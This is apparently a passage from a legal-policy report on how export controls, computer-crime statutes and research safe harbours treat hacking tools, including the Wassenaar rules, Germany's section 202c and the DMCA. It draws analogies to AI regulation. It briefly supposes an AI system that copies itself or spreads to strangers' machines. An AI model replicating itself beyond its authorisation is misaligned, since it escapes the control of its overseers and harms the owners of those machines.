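These were predictions about a rule that never took effect. The few documented cases come from countries that had already adopted the control.

The clearest example is Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest at a Tokyo conference in November 2015. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative normally sponsored the contest, bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the phones' makers. That September the organiser, Ruiu (2015), announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that HP had pulled out over Japan's version of the control. He called it "the first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, confirmed the withdrawal to Threatpost, a security news site, and said HP could see no easy way to get licences in real time as the research passed from contestant to sponsor to manufacturer.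 HP's written statement, quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, gave much the same reason. HP had reportedly spent over a million dollars on legal advice. Timpe wouldn't confirm that figure, but Ruiu insisted it was "not a joke".

Ruiu planned to run the contest without HP by handing the flaws directly to the manufacturers' representatives in Japan. The Zero Day Initiative, by then part of the security company Trend Micro, returned to Tokyo in October 2016 and awarded $215,000, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). In August 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced another contest with more than $500,000 in prizes. Wassenaar members didn't publish their corrections to the control until that December. The old text therefore made the contest difficult and expensive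 to sponsor, but not impossible.

Some of the difficulty came from people misreading the control. Before the Vancouver contest in March 2015, HP's Zero Day Initiative told contestants to consult lawyers because "exploits are export controlled items", according to an email described in Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. The Wassenaar drafters had deliberately left exploits uncontrolled, though HP still had reason to worry because explaining how to build the exploit could require a licence. If a large company's security team could misread the basic rule, individual researchers were likely to misread it too.

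The control may have led a British student, Grant Willcox, to withhold part of his research. His dissertation at Northumbria University covered ways around a free Microsoft tool that protects programs against memory attacks. The published version lacked several pages describing his exploits, and Threatpost called his work "one of the few publicly reported casualties" of the control. He blamed both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the university's ethics board, according to The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015). He wrote on his blog, tekwizz123 (2015), that he had asked the British government about the rules, and that officials forwarded his question to the Export Control Organisation. The control probably didn't prohibit him from publishing the exploits, because it exempts both exploits and software in the public domain. It's hard to say how much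 the law was to blame and how much the ethics board was.

One sponsor's withdrawal and one shortened dissertation are weak evidence that the control would cripple research. They probably understate the harm, though, because a researcher who decides not to send an email leaves no record for a journalist to report. Both cases suggest that confusion about a control can stop work that the control permits.

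### The changes of December 2017

The United States abandoned its draft and returned to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text. The Federal Register lists three significant changes.

Members first narrowed the description of the controlled tools. The 2013 text covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, and the new text replaces those terms with "command and control". This helps malware analysts, whose test systems exchange data with captured malware but usually aren't designed to direct it. It doesn't help penetration testers much, because their frameworks send commands to the software they plant. Members also kept the word "generation", so automatic exploit generation tools can still need a licence.

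The second change dealt with the licence requirement for explaining an exploit. A new note exempts know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, so applying them doesn't require classifying the code.

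This was the most useful revision, but the note doesn't cover two researchers who discuss a new type of attack when neither is responsible for fixing anything, even if both are defenders. It also covers only know-how, so it doesn't exempt a tool that a researcher sends with the report.

Finally, members excluded software that only provides updates. The update must run only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, and it must not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a controlled tool. Ordinary updaters were already outside the control, so the exclusion matters more for hot-patching tools, which the control arguably covered. This part of the control had not previously depended on the owner's permission, and it now does so only for updates.

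### License Exception ACE as a decision procedure

The United States put the revised control into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar members had first agreed to it. The default was much the same as in the 2015 draft. Exporters need a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had now written a broad exception, called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. Under the bureau's *Part 740*, a licence exception lets people export an item on stated conditions when they would otherwise need a licence.

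The Bureau of Industry and Security published a flowchart to show exporters how the rule works. For hacking tools, it comes down to five questions:

1. Does the control cover the item? It covers tools that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, software for developing those tools, and the related know-how. It doesn't cover exploits, published software, or know-how shared for disclosure or incident response.
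2. Is the item going to an embargoed country? If so, ACE is unavailable.
3. Is the recipient part of the government of a country in Group D, which contains the countries the US restricts for reasons such as national security or weapons proliferation? ACE is then unavailable, apart from narrow exceptions for police and national incident response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
4. Is the recipient a private body in one of the more sensitive parts of Group D, known as D:1 and D:5? ACE then covers the tools only for banks and other financial firms, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies, or for disclosure and incident response.
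5. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator? If so, ACE is unavailable whatever the destination.

The rules for deemed exports are looser. ACE lets a professor share controlled know-how with a Chinese graduate student in the United States, provided that the student isn't acting for a government in Group D and the professor has no reason to expect misuse. That removes much of Bratus's worry about his own laboratory, although the exception doesn't cover nationals of embargoed countries.

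The fifth question separates two products that the 2013 definition treated alike. A penetration-testing company can normally use ACE because its customers have permission for their attacks. On a literal reading, FinFisher's maker could never use ACE, even for a sale to police in an allied country, because its customers don't have the phone owners' permission and a judge's warrant doesn't count as that permission. Spyware may also fall under an older US control on secret listening devices, which requires a licence for every country.

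The question works because it concerns what the seller knows about a particular sale, but the answer also depends on how hard the seller looks. Several commenters asked when an exporter would have "reason to know" about misuse. According to the Federal Register (2022), the bureau replied that its general know-your-customer guidance was enough and declined to write guidance specific to this field.

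### Three exports under the rule

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's software and privately sends the company an exploit and an explanation of how it works. She needs no licence and doesn't have to consider ACE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) address almost exactly this case, and say that the exploit is not a controlled item and that the explanation counts as vulnerability disclosure. If she also sends a private tool for generating similar exploits, the disclosure note doesn't cover the tool, but ACE does, because Germany isn't in Group D. ACE would also let her send the explanation to a German friend who has no part in fixing the flaw. Under the 2015 draft, she would have needed a licence for the explanation, and the bureau might have presumed against granting one.

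Suppose an American company wants to sell its testing framework to a private carmaker in China, which is in Group D:1. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Issues Rule to Restrict Cyber Hacking Tools* names China and Russia among the countries whose access the rule restricts. The control covers the framework because it commands and delivers intrusion software, and the carmaker isn't one of the favoured buyers. The company might argue that the carmaker only wants to improve its own security, but the Bureau of Industry and Security rejects that as a general excuse, because not every customer is responsible for fixing vulnerabilities and not every transfer of a tool is part of disclosure or incident response. The company will probably need a licence. If the buyer were a Chinese bank, ACE would allow the sale unless the company had reason to expect misuse.

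If the Chinese government wants the same framework, the company needs a licence even if the ministry plans only to test its own network, or if the company is sending the tool to disclose a vulnerability. A researcher may still explain a flaw to a government body responsible for fixing it, because the note on know-how applies to every kind of recipient. This is easy to miss in the FAQs, because one answer says that exports to these governments need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure. That answer is about items the control still covers, and a reader has to combine it with other answers to see that an explanation may not be one of them.

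The line between private and government buyers can also be hard to draw, because anyone acting on a government's behalf counts as the government. In one of the bureau's examples, an American security professional trains the incident response staff of a partner company in a D:1 country. The partner has also invited a few government officials, who may bring their technical consultants. Because these guests are present, the trainer needs a licence to share controlled tools and information at an event that ACE would otherwise have covered.

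These questions don't apply to many real products, because commercial testing tools typically encrypt their data and the bureau classifies such tools under its older encryption rules, which have their own licence exception. A seller who knew that a customer planned unauthorised break-ins could therefore have avoided the fifth question by adding encryption to the tool. The bureau closed this loophole in May 2022 by adding the same knowledge test to the encryption exception. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) puts this change first in its account of the final rule.

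### What the repair left in place

The US rule still kept the 2013 definition of intrusion software, including the "standard execution path" and the test of whether software defeats a protection. One likely reason is that Wassenaar members change their list by consensus, whereas the bureau can write an American exception alone. The definition therefore remains broad, and most of the useful distinctions are in notes, which other countries share, and in exceptions that are only American.

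Some software meets the definition of intrusion software and is also designed to command or deliver other intrusion software. In its FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security classifies such software as intrusion software, which means that it isn't controlled. A company could therefore argue that its attack platform needs no licence because the platform hides from antivirus programs and copies data. The bureau presumably wanted to avoid controlling complicated exploits, but its answer makes a stealthier product less likely to need a licence.

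The rule also still favours developers who publish an attack tool over those who screen their customers, because the export regulations do not cover published software. This is hard to avoid in a law that protects open research, and it limits what any control on widely available tools can achieve.

The bureau received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule, which suggests the changes had satisfied many of the earlier critics. The remaining critics made some good points. One warned that companies would have to check whether foreign researchers and bug hunters had government ties before talking to them. The bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary, but thought it was justified to keep these tools from hostile governments. Others said the definitions of disclosure and incident response left out the routine sharing that prevents attacks. The bureau answered that the control had never covered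 much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products. That is true of general warnings, but it doesn't help researchers who exchange detailed methods for building exploits.

Lawyers disliked the complexity. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) described ACE as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. The bureau, however, expected exporters to use ACE for about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries for hacking tools and know-how, and to need licences for only about 50. It expected another 120 applications from changes to existing entries. But the bureau had no export records for the new entries and extrapolated from general trade statistics. A forecast also can't show how many applications the bureau later refused, or how many exporters gave up before applying.

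The cost estimate is even less convincing. The bureau assumed 170 applications at about half an hour each and put the yearly paperwork cost at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and the bureau replied that nobody had supplied a better figure. The estimate leaves out the work of deciding whether a licence is necessary, which is what HP reportedly spent its million dollars on.

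The text of ACE in force in August 2026 was still the May 2022 version, according to *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The objections to the narrow disclosure definitions and the checks on government ties therefore still apply. A small drafting error also remains. The opening paragraph refers readers to paragraph (c)(4) for the rule on unauthorised use, but the bureau moved that rule to (c)(5) when it tidied up the text, and (c)(4) now contains the rule on private buyers.

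A larger gap comes from making export the forbidden act. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that its regulations cover goods, software and know-how but not services. It also says that a tester who attacks a foreign client's network from a server in the United States exports nothing by running the software there. By the same reasoning, a company could break into phones for a foreign customer without a licence under this rule if it kept its controlled tools in the United States, although arms export rules or the criminal law on hacking might still stop it. A law that controlled only the export of AI model weights would have a similar gap, because a developer can sell access to a model over the internet without sending the weights anywhere.

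## Criminal offences for malware and hacking tools

Criminal law covers hackers who never send their tools abroad, and legislatures have written two kinds of offence for them. One punishes damaging a computer without authorisation, whatever software caused the damage. The other punishes making, possessing or supplying a tool because of its purpose, even if nobody has used it.

### Damage without authorisation

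The main American offence against malware doesn't mention malware. Under section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2008), a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the defendant knowingly caused "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command";
- the transmission caused damage, and the defendant intended the damage;
- the defendant had no authorisation to cause it;
- the damage was to a "protected computer".

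The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Protected computers include those that affect interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost any machine with an internet connection.

The first element covers anything a person can send to a computer, so the offence hardly depends on what is sent and can apply to messages that no sensible definition of malware would cover. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court let a house builder sue a trade union under this clause over large numbers of calls and emails from union supporters that had clogged the company's phones and inboxes.

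Section 502 of California's Penal Code, as set out in the California Legislature's *CA AB32*, defines a *computer contaminant* as any set of instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" in a computer "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information". The statute gives self-replicating viruses and worms as examples. Most ordinary software also records or transmits information, so permission is nearly all that separates it from a contaminant. A tracking script on a shopping website could be lawful for visitors who agreed to it and a contaminant for those who didn't. The offence, which the law firm David P. Shapiro Law lists as section 502(c)(8), is knowingly introducing a contaminant into a computer. The section doesn't punish people for writing or keeping one.

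A criminal who releases a worm that wipes strangers' files commits both offences. A worm that only spreads is a harder case, and it most resembles an AI system that copies itself. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he meant to spread slowly and unnoticed. It copied itself faster than he expected and brought thousands of machines to a halt. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law then required only intent to gain unauthorised access, not intent to cause damage. Under today's section 1030(a)(5)(A), a prosecutor would have to prove that he intended the damage. Two neighbouring clauses carry lighter penalties for people who break in on purpose and then cause damage recklessly or by accident. California's definition would cover the worm however fast it spread, since Morris designed it to install itself without permission.

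Suppose a printer company sends its customers an update that stops their printers from working with other firms' ink. The company knowingly transmitted a program and intended the result, and a printer that won't print is arguably less "available" than before. The federal case would then depend on authorisation. The customers probably agreed to terms that allowed updates, but may not have agreed to this one. Under California's wording, the case would also depend on who owns the *information*. The customer owns the printer, but the company owns the copyright in its software and could argue that it changed only its own information.

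A researcher who keeps ten thousand captured worms on a disk commits neither offence. She can also email one to a colleague, because she intends no damage. But running one, even on her own test machine, could be an offence in California, because the law defines a contaminant by what its author designed it to do and prohibits introducing one into "any" computer. A separate provision protects people doing their jobs, such as the staff of an antivirus company, but it would not help a hobbyist. A prosecutor is unlikely to bring such a case, but the drafters could have ruled it out by requiring that the introduction itself be unauthorised, much as the federal statute requires the damage to be unauthorised.

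### Where authorisation is unclear

A court can distinguish a penetration tester from a thief by looking for a contract authorising the work, which is easier to establish than a program's purpose. A test based on authorisation therefore works where the technical description of intrusion software failed, although it doesn't always give a clear answer.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid password, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under another part of section 1030, which covers people who obtain information by exceeding their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. The majority held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that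 are off limits to him, not by using permitted ones for a bad reason. The majority warned that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy could be a criminal.

The majority compared the question to whether a gate is up or down. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password prompt, counts as a gate, or whether a contract term can too. The case concerned access. The damage offence has its own authorisation requirement, so someone authorised to log in may still commit a crime by destroying what he finds.

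Whether a contract can make access unauthorised matters to people who make tools. Rasch (2009), in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one*, gives the example of *jailbreaking*, in which people remove the restrictions on their own phones. Apple had argued that this broke American copyright law. Rasch points out that if Apple's objection made the access unauthorised, a jailbreaking program would be a tool for breaking into a phone that the user owns. A software company could turn testing tools into criminal ones by banning testing in its licence.

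Some products, such as cars, also contain components from many manufacturers, each with rights in its own software. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from Germany's informatics society, argue that a tester can hardly get permission from all of them. They cite an independent security researcher who asked companies for permission and heard back from 15%. Only about 13% of those he asked let him test without restrictions, and some took months to reply. Authorisation is therefore a good way to distinguish hired testers from thieves, but people who look for flaws uninvited in order to report them often lack it too.

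A rule about authorisation could distinguish an AI model that an engineer copies onto a rented server from one that spreads to strangers' machines. It wouldn't stop a company from building a dangerous system on its own computers, because the company can authorise anything done on them.

### Three ways to describe a criminal tool

Laws against damage also generally apply only after the damage is done, so many countries punish some of the preparation. They usually follow the *Budapest Convention*, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 covers a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" unauthorised access, interception or interference with data or systems. Countries that join must punish people who make, sell, obtain, import, distribute or possess one, but only if they act intentionally, without right, and with the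 intent that someone use it for such an offence. A separate paragraph excludes acts without a criminal purpose, such as "authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would almost never be able to prove it. They also rejected covering every tool and letting guilt depend on intent alone. They expected the test of primary design to exclude most dual-use tools by itself. The treaty let countries opt out of nearly all of Article 6, as long as they punished the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and similar access data.

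Britain took roughly the course that the drafters had rejected. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to any "article", including any program or data. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used for a computer crime, and another to obtain one for that purpose. Supplying an article while "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime is a separate offence, which requires no such intention. Rasch quotes the intention and the belief as parts of a single offence, which makes the law look milder than it is.

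Germany's section 202c, known as the *Hackerparagraph*, took effect on 11 August 2007. It covers anyone who "prepares" an offence of data espionage or data interception by making, obtaining, selling, supplying or distributing "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an act". Parliament later raised the maximum sentence from one year to two.

| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
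|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Program "designed or adapted primarily" for a computer offence | Any program or data | Program whose "purpose" is a computer offence |
| Mental element | Intent that someone use it for an offence | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that criminal use is likely | Preparing an offence, by oneself or someone else |
| Authorised testing | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

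The German drafters left out both "primarily" and the paragraph on authorised testing. The German constitutional court's order on the law, *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), shows how much confusion this caused even among the people who wrote it. The government's explanation of the bill said that a program need not be meant exclusively for crime, and that it was enough if crime was *also* one of its objective purposes. The upper house of parliament asked whether this protected well-meaning security tests. The government replied that the offence did not cover dual-use tools at all, which is hard to reconcile with "also".

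Experts had pointed out the problem before the bill passed. Stuckenberg, a legal scholar, told a parliamentary committee in March 2007 that people can commit these crimes with harmless everyday programs, so a program's suitability for crime must not be enough for criminal liability. The committee agreed and wrote in its report that courts should read the section in line with Article 6, but it recommended the bill unchanged. The German law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte noted in *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007) that Austria had put the treaty's test of design into its own statute. The firm suggested that a legislature that refuses such an easy correction might want the broad version.

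### What German researchers did

Security researchers based their interpretations on the text of the statute rather than the committee's report. Thomas Dullien, who ran a security company, told Dark Reading (*Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law*, 2007) that a shop assistant could be committing an offence by selling Windows XP to a customer who said he would use it for hacking. Felix Lindner, one of the experts who had advised parliament, thought a conference speaker could go to prison if someone in the audience used his talk to commit a crime.

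Many of them took their work offline. Stefan Esser had published a series of exploits to demonstrate flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007) reported that he removed all of the exploit code as the law came into force. In a notice reproduced in a Harvard blog post, *repercussions of bad german laws on security research* (2009), he told visitors that such programs were illegal "because someone COULD use them to commit crimes". The website Phenoelit passed its list of default passwords to an operator abroad. HD Moore, the American creator of the penetration-testing framework Metasploit, told Dark Reading that he was staying out of Germany.

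Others tried to provoke a test case. The security company n.runs had withdrawn a program for cracking Bluetooth connections but restored it in September. Zoller (2007), in *n.runs AG puts §202 law to the test*, announced that the company was fed up with the "ambiguity and confusion". The online magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the government's information security agency for promoting John the Ripper, a well-known password cracker. According to Wegener (2008), prosecutors in Bonn rejected the complaint within a month, and the magazine challenged their decision.

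None of this led to a conviction. Two years later, Rasch, a former US prosecutor who had handled the Morris case, found no reported prosecutions under the section. He gets the TecChannel affair backwards, describing it as an investigation of the magazine. He also writes that numerous security companies announced they were leaving Germany, but he doesn't name any. The better-documented harm is that researchers withdrew code that, as it turned out, they were probably allowed to publish, while criminals had no reason to withdraw theirs.

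### The constitutional court's order

Three people asked the constitutional court to strike the section down. One was a manager at a penetration-testing company, which used dual-use tools and malware from anonymous hacker forums. The second was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools and knew that a few of them had misused the tools. The third was a Linux user who worried about having *nmap*, a program that scans a network for computers and open connections. On 18 May 2009, the judges refused to hear any of the complaints, on the grounds that the law didn't apply to what these people were doing. Dullien had predicted in 2007 that the court would eventually strike the law down.

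The order depends on the difference between purpose and suitability. The Bundesverfassungsgericht consulted several dictionaries, which define "purpose" as what somebody wants to achieve. A program can be suitable for crime, even especially suitable, without anyone having made it for crime. The judges added that other sections of the criminal code, such as the one on counterfeiting equipment, do refer to suitability, so parliament knew how to write such a test. They concluded that a program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for these offences. A broader reading would breach the constitution, which requires a criminal law to be definite.

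The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program has no definite purpose, because its purpose depends on who uses it and why. This resembles Bratus's argument about intrusion software. The judges considered the developer's intention and ignored that of later users. But they required some outward sign of the developer's intention, which could be in the program's design or in marketing that clearly aims at illegal use. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "designed or marketed for use" similarly in *Hoffman Estates*.

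On this reading, nmap and the professor's teaching tools were outside the offence. Esser's exploits, which he wrote to show that the flaws were real, were almost certainly outside it too. The malware from the hacker forums could still be covered, since criminals had probably written it for crime, but the testing company lacked the mental element of the offence. It used the malware only on the computers of clients who had agreed to the test, so it wasn't preparing unauthorised access. The judges advised such companies to document their procedures and their clients' permission.

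The mental element protects much less than it seems to, so people who publish tools rely mainly on the narrow definition of the item. German law treats a person as acting intentionally if they think a result is possible and accept it, which is called *conditional intent*. The judges assumed, as most commentators did, that this was enough for section 202c. Someone with entirely honest aims can therefore commit the offence by posting real malware where anyone can download it, if they expect some people to misuse it and accept that. The professor might have had the required intent, because he had heard about his students' misuse and carried on teaching. The judges didn't have to decide this, because his tools weren't the kind of program the section covers.

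The order was good news for the industry, and Korolkova (2009) announced it in *Password Recovery Tools Are Legal In Germany*, on the blog of a company that sells such tools. But the order left the details to the criminal courts, and parliament never amended the statute to match. In August 2026 Petersen and colleagues were still calling on the government to amend or abolish section 202c, and to punish the criminal use of tools instead of their production. They write that researchers can't learn to use these tools without slipping into illegality. Given the 2009 order, that overstates the problem for dual-use tools, but it also shows that a reassuring judgment doesn't reach everyone who reads the statute. The governing coalition has promised legal certainty for security research, but Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, calls this no more than a nebulous declaration of intent.

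The German purpose test would exempt most general-purpose AI models. A model that writes excellent exploits is suitable for crime, perhaps especially suitable, but its developer trained it for thousands of other uses. The purpose test worked for hacking tools because people write some of them for criminals. A legislature worried about what a model *can* do would have to return to a test of suitability for crime, and would again face the problem of criminalising legitimate work.

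### Ransomware and the United Nations convention

In the United States, Michigan in 2018 and Maryland in 2021 made it an offence to possess ransomware with the intent to introduce it into someone else's computer without authorisation. Maryland also exempts research, although a researcher who keeps samples to study them lacks that intent anyway. These laws let the police act when they find ransomware on a suspect's laptop along with evidence of intent, such as a list of hospitals or a message to an accomplice. Without such evidence, intent may be hard to prove.

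Maryland's definition has a flaw that probably came from copying. It describes ransomware as a contaminant or lock that someone places in a computer without authorisation, and that blocks access while the person responsible demands payment. California used nearly the same words in a 2016 law, where they make sense because the offence is introducing ransomware into a victim's computer. But a program still on the criminal's own disk isn't ransomware under a literal reading, because it hasn't locked anything and nobody has demanded payment. A court would probably read the definition as describing what the program is for, but a possession offence should define the item as it exists before use. An AI law that banned possession of the weights of "a model that has replicated itself" would have the same flaw.

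The United Nations has taken up the Budapest approach. The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it, and by the end of 2025 far fewer than 40 had done so. Article 11, on the misuse of devices, repeats most of Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, including the phrase "designed or adapted primarily", the requirement of intent and the exclusion for authorised testing.

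More than a hundred security researchers and other signatories objected to the draft in an open letter that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, submitted in February 2024. They wanted the treaty to require malicious intent and to protect good-faith research explicitly. The tool offence may not protect such research, even though it excludes anything made without a criminal purpose, because the purpose can be any of the treaty's other offences, including access "without right". For example, a researcher might write a program to check hospital websites for a dangerous flaw, without asking the hospitals, so that she can warn them. If the check counts as illegal access, she has written a program primarily for committing an offence, and she intends to use it for that. The exclusion for testing doesn't help her because nobody authorised the test.

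A tool offence is therefore too broad if the underlying offence is too broad. Germany has the same problem, because its law on spying on data applies regardless of why someone got past a security measure. The objection is sound, but a better definition of "device" wouldn't resolve it. The treaty allows countries to require dishonest intent for illegal access, and countries that don't require it would have to protect researchers separately.

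### One password cracker, three tests

John the Ripper is a program that guesses passwords. A well-run system stores each password as a *hash*, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to turn back into it. The program hashes millions of likely passwords and looks for matches. An administrator uses it to find colleagues whose passwords are too weak, and a thief uses it the same way on a stolen file of hashes. EDRi's *Legislation banning "Hacking tools" in Germany* quotes critics who complained that the German law didn't distinguish password crackers from password recovery tools, but there may be no technical difference between the two.

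The "primarily designed for" test depends on what the developer made. John the Ripper is a tool for finding weak passwords, so it is lawful to write, publish and download. It is still lawful when the thief has it, so the police have to charge him with something else, such as attempting to break in. This test gives developers the most certainty of the three, but it doesn't cover someone who copies the program unchanged, renames it and sells it on a criminal forum as a way into stolen accounts. The marketing is plainly criminal, but the seller didn't design or adapt anything, and the original developer had honest aims. Conversely, if a criminal writes a better password cracker for thieves, it falls under the definition even when a bank downloads it to test its own passwords. The bank then has to rely on its lack of criminal intent.

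The words "intended for" give the right result in these cases. The forum seller is guilty if he wants his customers to succeed, and the thief is guilty as soon as he downloads the program. The administrator, the bank and the developer are not guilty, even if the developer knows that thieves are among her users. But intent is hard to prove. Rasch imagines a hacker who tells his customers "with a wink and a nod" not to use the tool for crime, and prosecutors would need other evidence to show that he didn't mean it. The test also doesn't cover a seller who is indifferent and would supply either side.

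The phrase "likely to be used for" appeals to legislators because it covers sellers who don't care how their products are used. A shopkeeper who sells a password cracker to a man with a stolen password file is guilty whatever he hoped would happen. But the test is dangerous for anyone who publishes software, because it's unclear whether it applies to each copy or to all copies together. Suppose that 1% of the people who download a program are thieves. Any particular copy is then very unlikely to help a criminal, but if 1,000 people download the program independently, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If the test applies to all copies together, it would forbid the publication of almost any popular security tool. Under their guidance, British prosecutors should consider how widely people use a program for legitimate purposes, but the statute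 contains no such limit. A drafter could add one by requiring that the supplier believed a *particular* recipient would probably misuse the tool. The shopkeeper would still be guilty, but a developer would not be liable unless she knew who was downloading her program and why.

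## Exemptions and safe harbours for security research

A carefully defined tool offence protects people who write and publish software. But a researcher who checks hospital websites for a dangerous flaw without asking the hospitals still needs an exemption, because her legal problem is the access rather than the software.

### Four kinds of protection

People use the term *safe harbour* loosely for four kinds of protection. Legislators can leave research out of the definition of the offence, as the Budapest Convention does in its paragraph on authorised testing. The 2017 note that exempts vulnerability disclosure from export control works the same way. They can instead create a *defence*, which a researcher raises after being charged or sued. A *standing permission*, such as License Exception ACE, lets anyone who meets its conditions do what would otherwise be illegal. The weakest protection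 is a prosecutor's promise not to bring charges.

| Protection | Who must prove it | What the researcher must do | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Does it bind later governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the definition | The other side must usually show that the law covers her | Stay within the excluded conduct | Yes, under the same law | Until the legislature amends it |
| Defence at trial | Usually the researcher | Meet the conditions and keep evidence | Only if it covers civil claims | Until the legislature amends it |
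| Standing permission | Usually the researcher | Meet the conditions before acting | Only if the statute gives it that effect | No, an agency can withdraw it or let it lapse |
| Prosecutor's promise | Nobody, since the prosecutor decides | Convince the prosecutor | No | No |

The wording of a statute doesn't always show whether an exemption is an exclusion from the ban or a defence that the defendant must prove. "It is not a violation" sounds like an exclusion, but American courts generally expect a person who relies on an exception to prove that it applies, at least in civil cases.

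### Copy protection and Felten's paper

Section 1201 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, enacted as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids people to *circumvent* a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting a film or bypassing a password. Software is a copyrighted work too, so the ban can apply to someone who examines the program in her own car. *Expanded Protections for Security Researchers Under DMCA Sec. 1201* (2018), by the security company Rapid7, points out that independent researchers risk criminal penalties and lawsuits if they lack the copyright holder's permission.

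The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the technical protections on copyrighted works, has two exemptions for security researchers. The first covers encryption research. The researcher must have obtained her copy lawfully, must need to break the protection for her research, and must first have made a good-faith effort to get permission. A court also considers how she shared her findings, whether she works, studies or has training in the field, and whether and when she told the copyright owner. The second exemption covers security testing and requires authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. For this exemption, a court considers whether she used the results solely for that owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. Neither exemption applies if her work breaks any other law, including the federal hacking statute.

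In 2000 a federal court in New York rejected both exemptions as defences when film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The judge found no evidence that the defendants were doing encryption research, had asked for permission or had shared their results with the studios. That was a fair result for a magazine, but the ruling shows that a real researcher would need a lot of documentation to qualify.

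The best-known threat against researchers followed within a year. A music industry group planned to put digital *watermarks*, hidden signals for identifying copies, in recordings, and had offered the public a prize for removing them. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues succeeded, but gave up any claim to the money so that they could publish. In April 2001 a recording industry executive warned them by letter that presenting their paper could expose them to legal action under the 1998 act, and they withdrew it from a conference. They asked a court to declare that they had a right to publish, and the industry replied that it had never intended to sue. Felten's team presented the paper at another conference in August, and in November a judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a real dispute.

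The exemption for encryption research might not have helped. The statute defines encryption technology as "the scrambling and descrambling of information using mathematical formulas or algorithms", and a watermark adds a faint signal to music without scrambling it. The organisers had also invited the attack, so the dispute was mainly about publishing the method. But the letter worked without any court deciding these questions, and a defence that has to be proved at trial is of little use to researchers who can't risk one.

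### Permission to act without permission to supply tools

Section 1201 also forbids people to make, import, provide or "otherwise traffic in" circumvention tools. A tool is illegal if it was designed primarily for circumvention, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than circumvention, or if the seller knowingly markets it for circumvention. The second test favours commercial products over free research tools. In reasoning reproduced by Digital Law Online, a congressional committee thought ordinary encryption-testing tools would be safe because they have a "legitimate and substantial commercial purpose".

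Every three years the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. But an exemption is no defence in a case about any other part of the copyright title, including the ban on tools. The Librarian can therefore let a researcher break the lock on a voting machine's software, but can't let a company sell her the program to do it. If she lacks the skill to write her own, she can't use the exemption, and even writing one may be risky because the statute forbids people to "manufacture" a tool. Congress had a sensible reason for this rule, since a program sold to researchers works equally well for pirates.

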